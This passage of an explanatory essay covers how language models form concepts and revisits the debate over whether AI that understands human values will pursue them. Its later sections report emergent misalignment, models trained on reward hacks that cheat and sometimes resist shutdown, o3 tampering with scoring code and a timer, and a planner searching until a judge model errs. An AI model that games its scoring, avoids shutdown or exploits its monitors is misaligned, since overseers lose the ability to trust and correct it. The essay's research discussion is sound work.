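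Three of the five models were built on the same earlier language model, BERT, and their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation, so translation could add little. The pairs built on different language models are a better test. Their matches were no better than chance without translation and 82 to 100 per cent correct with it.

The method, which Jha and colleagues had trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia, worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, it found the right match 60 per cent of the time for one pair of differently built models, but only 1 per cent of the time for another. Both sets of training passages had also come from the same source, so the two sets of embeddings covered the same mixture of topics. The experiment shows that text models arrange such passages in very similar ways, but it can't show why, because all the models had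 learned from human writing.

### Robins, penguins and language models

Networks could agree with one another and still sort things differently from people. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with the results of classic psychology experiments. They combined ratings from experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the embeddings.

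The researchers used a standard clustering program to divide each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They then measured how well the groups matched the categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The average was about 0.45 for embeddings of single words as they enter the model, and about 0.55 for the best layer inside it. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

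The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's embedding of "bird" was closer to "robin" than to "penguin". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were usually worse at typicality than the input layer.

This is a narrow test of typicality, because a robin could lie in the middle of a model's cluster of birds, as a typical bird should, without lying close to the word "bird". The test also doesn't show how a model would rate the typicality of robins and penguins if prompted.

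Shani and colleagues then compared how models and people trade compression against detail. Let X be the items and C the groups. A grouping's score is:

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

The score has two parts, and lower scores are better. The first part, the mutual information I(X;C), measures how finely the grouping divides the items. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, and the same items in four groups of two give 2 bits. The second part is high when dissimilar items share a group. β, which was 1 in this study, sets the weight of this second part.

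The clusters taken from the models always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that are richer and more useful for flexible reasoning. But the score rewards groups whose members lie close to their centre, and the clustering program looks for such groups. This put the human categories at a disadvantage, since nobody had chosen them to meet that criterion.

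The result also seems to conflict with the efficiency of colour words, perhaps because the studies measured different things. The colour studies measured how much a listener learns from a word. Shani and colleagues had no such independent measure and used the spread of the embeddings instead. A category such as "furniture" may look inefficient on their measure and still be informative enough for people's needs.

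### Is there one correct list of concepts?

Embeddings show which items a network places together, but not which concepts it uses to do so. Many researchers look for these concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of candidate concepts, called features, and approximates the network's activity at each moment as a sum of only a few of them. One feature might be active when the text is about chemistry, and another when it mentions Germany.

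Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They called a set of features canonical if it was unique, complete, and made up of features that could not be divided further.

Leask and colleagues began by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features made the smaller autoencoder more accurate, so it had been incomplete. Others duplicated what it already had. They then trained a new autoencoder on the features of a large existing one, and found that many of those features could be split into more basic ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

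Larger autoencoders combine concepts because training rewards them for using few features at a time. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and uses only one. It may therefore learn "blue square" even if blue things are no more likely than others to be square. In that case, a word for the combination would save nothing by Yudkowsky's rule.

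Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. This shows that the method has many acceptable answers for the same model, which makes it a poor way to decide whether two different models share a concept. It doesn't show that the model has no definite concepts, since the model was the same each time.

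The disagreement may matter less than the percentage suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict its output. Most of the others respond to rare details of wording. Even these often describe the same small region of the network's space in different ways, as two surveyors might measure the same field along different axes. Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for a similar result, where two minds' concepts match only in small groups.

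Researchers have also begun to use autoencoders to study typicality. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the human ratings collected by Shani's team with the number of features shared by pairs such as "hawk" and "bird". It extends the earlier study with a new measure but does not independently replicate it.

### A shared world or shared data?

Networks might agree because they have all learned the same structure in the world, or because people made their training data. Many large language models learn from the same collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, whose writers already divide animals into birds and fish. The study by Shani's team is consistent with the second explanation. It found that Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn mainly from which words appear near each other, matched human categories about as well as many modern models. A system can therefore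 recover many human categories from human writing alone.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small networks, varied how many training examples the two had in common, and found that more overlap generally made the networks more alike. They measured similarity with CKA, but the networks in each pair had the same design, so differences in size could not have produced the trend. Even with no examples in common, both networks learned from the same collection of pictures or text, so the experiment doesn't show how similar they would be if their data came from different collections.

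They also varied the task while keeping the pictures the same. Each picture had a shape, a digit and a colour. Two networks were less alike if one learned to name the shape and the other the digit, and more alike if both learned to name all three. The task therefore affects a network's categories. But the set had a class for every combination of 8 shapes, 10 digits and 10 colours, so the colour presumably gave little or no information about the shape. A world like that has no clusters in Yudkowsky's sense, and little else that would make networks with different tasks converge.

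Agreement between vision and language models is harder to explain by shared examples, because one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this argument, but says it is still an open question whether agreement between large models comes from shared data or from shared structure in the world. People also decide what to photograph and which photographs to put online, so their interests shape the pictures as well as the text. Huh and colleagues mention that developers often want AI to think like people and may favour designs that do.

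Philosophers have also objected that matching patterns of similarity can't establish what a network represents (*The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). In Yudkowsky's example, a network that represents human smiles and one that represents anything smile-shaped could give identical results on ordinary photographs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality.

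An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the world and the human descriptions independently. Researchers could simulate Yudkowsky's factory and train one network on pictures of the objects and another on measurements of their weight and texture. In some simulations, the properties would go together as they do in bleggs and rubes, and in others each property would be random. Each network would also receive descriptions of the objects, either from people who all used the same categories or from two groups whose categories were unrelated.

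| | The two networks' describers use unrelated categories | The two networks' describers use the same categories |
|---|---|---|
| Properties go together | Agreement would come from the world | Either cause could produce agreement |
| Properties are random | No agreement expected | Agreement would come from the descriptions |

The top left and bottom right cells would show how much effect each cause has without the other. Researchers would need to correct the scores for chance, include untrained networks for comparison, and use enough objects to test fine distinctions. They should also add some objects unlike any in the training data.

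A simulation can't show which cause matters more in existing models. To find out, researchers could compare a network trained on human writing about animals with one trained only on the animals' DNA. If both networks placed the same species close together, shared writing could not be the reason. If they agreed only on broad divisions, such as birds and fish, the world would explain those categories, but the finer agreement among language models might still come from the people who wrote their training data.

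## Does a language model that understands a word settle the 2008 argument?

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that counted molecular smiley faces as smiles. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, bet in a later comment under the essay that a language model would not make this mistake. He tested one, and it answered correctly. Turner thought this damaged the essay's main point. He believed Yudkowsky had relied on counting the concepts that fit the training data and had been too pessimistic about the inductive biases of real learners.

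Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of building a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, which he said people had believed in during the 1950s. Sixteen years later, neural networks played chess very well. One of the networks in DeepMind's program for the board game Go had already won 85 per cent of its games against a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. It did this by recognising good moves, without any search.

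### Barnett's challenge and Yudkowsky's reply

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made the challenge more carefully in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. But MIRI had also written about "value identification", the problem of specifying a function that returns how good people would judge any given outcome to be. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't supply such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to supplying one, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's.

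Barnett quoted older work to show that MIRI had expected value identification to be difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called a fairly realistic picture of AI for fiction. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky described a machine that grants wishes literally. If someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, the machine can grant the wish by throwing her out of it. Language models usually do what people mean, so Barnett concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had thought, but not that anyone had made an AI care about human values.

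Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was giving it the right preferences, because all the complexity of human values has to get into what the AI wants. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but would not solve the main problem. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same distinction.

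Yudkowsky's 2008 writing supports both readings. Zack Davis pointed to a sentence in *Magical Categories* where Yudkowsky calls the real problem of Friendly AI "one of communication", meaning that no training data can fully convey a boundary such as "good". This implies that the AI would fail because it had not learned the boundary. But Yudkowsky also told Shane Legg in the comments that an unfriendly AI would naturally form the category of things that people approve of, and that it would model their moral reasoning accurately and use the model to manipulate them. The essay's example of an AI that collects real human smiles also doesn't depend on the AI having a mistaken concept.

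Barnett's case is stronger on timing. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it matched people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were so, an AI able to explain human values would arrive too late to help anyone design a safe AI. But people had models that could explain human values while they could still retrain them and switch them off.

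Much of the argument conflates three questions: whether a machine can learn the concept, whether training can make that concept its goal, and whether the concept still works when a powerful system searches for whatever fits it best.

### Can a machine learn the concept?

A language model that understands a word can settle the argument for everyday concepts. Turner's test is weak evidence by itself, because the model had probably read about molecular smiley faces. Davis addressed a similar doubt in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia shows that GPT-4 can reason about what a paperclip-maximising AI would want. Doomimir objects that the example must have been in its training data, and she answers that she got much the same result after replacing "paperclips" with a nonsense word.

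Simplicia also has a reply to the argument from counting concepts. Researchers trained a small network on 80 per cent of the problems in addition modulo 59, where the sum starts again from zero on reaching 59, as hours do on a clock. It then solved the remaining problems correctly. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 such problems, so the researchers had held back about 696. The number of ways to answer those 696, right or wrong, is:

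59⁶⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹²³²

All of these fit the training data perfectly, but only one is correct. The network's inductive bias favoured the correct one, and the network did the sums by placing the numbers around a circle. As Doomimir points out, the example doesn't prove that "goodness" is equally easy to learn, because addition has a single consistent answer. But it shows that we can't predict failure just from the huge number of wrong concepts that fit the data.

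Language models learned about happiness from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they want and why, so their success doesn't show that Hibbard's pictures of faces would have been enough. It fits much better with what Legg predicted in 2008 for a system with many sources of information.

One commenter on Barnett's post thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the answers people give when someone asks them what is good. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for much longer. GPT-4 could give the first kind of answer, but so could an ordinary person. Nobody has a way to check whether a model has learned what people would want in MIRI's sense. For example, a model can explain both sides of the Schiavo case, but people don't agree on a correct answer to compare its answer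 with.

This matters less if the aim is only to avoid a disaster. Barnett quoted a later essay in which Yudkowsky said he was asking only for an AI that would probably not kill everyone, not for one with perfect values. The ordinary concept of harm that language models already have would be enough for that.

### Can training make the concept the goal?

Paul Crowley replied to Turner that the model's answer was just what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people would give a low rating to an answer that confused a molecular smiley with happiness. A system that cared only about its ratings would therefore give the right answer too. Doomimir compares such a system to a captive alien who learns to play a kind character on stage. Knowing that her character is obedient doesn't help the director find out whether she is planning to escape.

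Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, rejected the assumption behind this reply in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that training a system to do something rarely makes it want to do that thing as well as possible. Water flows downhill, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds so that it can sink further. Language models learn by predicting text, but when people tell them that they can influence their own future training data, they choose whatever suits the role in the prompt rather than simply choosing the texts that are easiest to predict.

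Pope thinks rewards strengthen whatever a system was doing when it received them. A machine rewarded for making people happy might therefore learn to help people without ever aiming to produce smiles. He doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he denies that the objection about molecular smiley faces refutes it, because that objection depends on untested beliefs about what training produces.

If Pope is right, the danger of an AI that pursues its reward literally is smaller than Yudkowsky supposed. But the same reasoning weakens the optimists' case, since a system trained to be kind may not adopt kindness as its aim either. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4's good behaviour could be fake, but he thought it more plausible that it came from training that had generalised in the natural way.

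Experiments show that a system can learn the wrong aim from correct rewards. Davis discussed one in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a second dialogue between the same two characters. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right-hand end anyway. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, much as two meanings of "smile" fitted the same labels in the 2008 argument. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. Doomimir asks whether anyone would have thought of this fix before seeing the failure, since a very powerful AI's mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

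The two characters also disagree about mistakes in the training data. Simplicia mentions that networks can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, then on average, of every 21 labels for a picture of a 7, three will be "7" (the correct one and two lucky guesses) and each wrong digit will appear only twice. So the right answer is still the most common. But this works only because the errors are spread over many wrong answers. If the people rating an AI all make the same mistake, such as believing a convincing lie, more ratings will reinforce the lie. This is how ARC's human simulator gains its advantage over an honest reporter.

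In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training could change a model far more than intended, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code containing a security flaw, with no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave almost none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice.

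Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the users' requests so that they asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. It also mattered whether the assistant in the examples appeared to be harming someone who trusted it.

The first model praised slavery although nobody had trained it to. Insecure code, cruel advice and contempt for humans have little in common as text, but the model seems to represent them together, so training it to produce one made the others more likely. This suggests that it had learned something like a category of "bad", and that the category affected what it did as well as what it could describe. Chen and colleagues found further support for this in *Persona vectors*, another 2025 paper listed by Evans.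 They identified directions in models' internal activity that corresponded to traits such as malice and flattery, and these directions helped predict how further training would change a model's character.

The result gives some support to both sides. If many kinds of bad behaviour are linked inside a model, developers may be able to discourage them together without listing every one. But a few thousand examples of insecure code partly undid the good behaviour that GPT-4o's developers had trained into it. The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model learned some of the broader lesson, but inconsistently. About four in five of its answers were still acceptable, even on questions chosen to reveal the problem.

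Models can generalize from milder misconduct too. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues, including Evans, trained models on about 1,000 examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as satisfying the stated test for a poem without writing a good one. The models then cheated at new tasks, and one of them, GPT-4.1, also sometimes tried to avoid being shut down. A third study from the same group, *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pass traits to another through data consisting only of numbers. People who inspected those numbers would have no obvious way to tell which traits the second model would learn.

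Models also exploit the wording of a task without any special training in cheating. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 manipulated the scoring in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see how its work would be scored. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program. It found the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated, returned that, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

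This is a clear case of a model that could identify what people wanted but did something else. It differs from the old stories about genies in that o3 could describe what was wrong with its solution, whereas the broom in *Fantasia* did not know that Mickey would object to a flood. The most likely explanation is that training had rewarded high scores on similar tasks, including scores that earlier versions had got by cheating.

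The problem has continued since o3. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) warns that an agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. These examples are invented, and most agents would handle the request sensibly, but an agent with access to a bank account needs to do so almost every time.

Developers can therefore train models to act on human concepts in most ordinary situations, which is more than many readers of the 2008 essays expected. But they can't yet ensure that a model is acting on the concept they chose rather than on something that correlated with it in training.

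### Does the concept hold under heavy optimisation?

Even if training did give an AI the intended concept, that concept would have been accurate only on things similar to its training examples, and a powerful AI might look for things very different from those.

People have argued about this using pictures of faces. Yudkowsky had claimed that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one part could ruin the result. In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered that faces seem fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks terrible. Yet AI systems, she noted, had learned to produce faces without leaving out the nose. Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image such a system scored as most face-like, out of all possible images, also looked human.

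Grace and Soares were talking about different operations. Grace had in mind systems that sample from a generator, which learns which images are common in its training data and produces more like them. One commenter noted that even the image at the centre of a generator's range is a normal face. Soares was thinking of a search through all possible images for the one that a classifier scores as most like a face. Earlier programs that pushed up a classifier's score in this way produced nightmarish pictures full of repeated eyes and other features.

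For example, suppose a classifier gives an ordinary photograph of a face a score of 0.98 and a strange pattern of overlapping eyes 0.999, and the generator is a billion times as likely to produce the photograph as the pattern. The classifier is only slightly wrong about the pattern. Someone who samples from the generator will almost never see the pattern, but someone who searches for the highest score will choose it every time.

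Many image generators combine the two methods. In simplified form, they favour images for which this total is high:

log P(image) + w × log(score)

P(image) is how probable the generator considers the image, and w sets how much weight the classifier gets. With the numbers above, the photograph ranks above the pattern until w reaches about 1,080, and below it after that. So a concept with a small flaw can work well when the classifier gets moderate weight and fail when it gets more. A commenter reported a similar effect in programs that make plans the way image generators make pictures. Giving more weight to the score produced plans that scored higher but were less realistic.

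Grace's example is therefore good evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts remain accurate under an intense search for the highest score. Soares's example shows that such a search can go wrong, but not that future AI systems will search this way. Another commenter doubted that any known agent does, since people don't want to befriend whatever would most strongly activate the part of their brain that recognises friends.

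Staying close to familiar examples, as Yudkowsky suggested in his burrito example, would keep an AI away from the strange pattern. Critics of the face analogy thought this would be too restrictive for an AI meant to do something new. There are plenty of ordinary faces to copy, but curing a disease that is now incurable may require a plan unlike any that people have carried out.

The same difficulty affects Barnett's suggestion of using a language model to judge outcomes. Doomimir argues that a strong enough planner would find ways to fool the judge, whether the judge is a person or a model. Suppose a model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who submits a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail. But if the errors are independent, a planner that tries 50,000 different harmful plans has this chance of getting at least one approved:

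1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The judge is just as accurate in both cases. It fails in the second because the planner keeps looking until it finds a mistake.

Pope answers that a well-trained AI would have no reason to keep looking. Humans have exploitable weaknesses too, and he thinks extreme pain or hunger could make anyone behave badly, but people avoid such situations when they can because they don't want to lose their values. He observed that users work hard to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, while ChatGPT doesn't try to trick itself. Barnett is also hopeful, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so a judge might keep up with a somewhat cleverer planner.

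Both answers are reasonable, but Pope's depends on the previous question, because an AI avoids exploiting its judge only if training has given it the right aims. The behaviour of o3 is discouraging because nobody told it to attack the scoring code, and it found the weaknesses while trying to do well. Davis's position allows for this. Simplicia makes only the "weak claim" that ordinary training methods are not obviously doomed, and she agrees that obedience could break down in a much more powerful system. She asks when that would happen and in what kind of system, and Doomimir can't tell her.

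The dispute was no closer to resolution in November 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had supported their new book on AI with parables and vague theory instead of evidence. Direct evidence about the effects of extreme optimisation is hard for either side to get. Researchers can measure how o3 treats a flawed scoring program, but they can't safely build a system far more capable than its judges and let it search to see what it would do.
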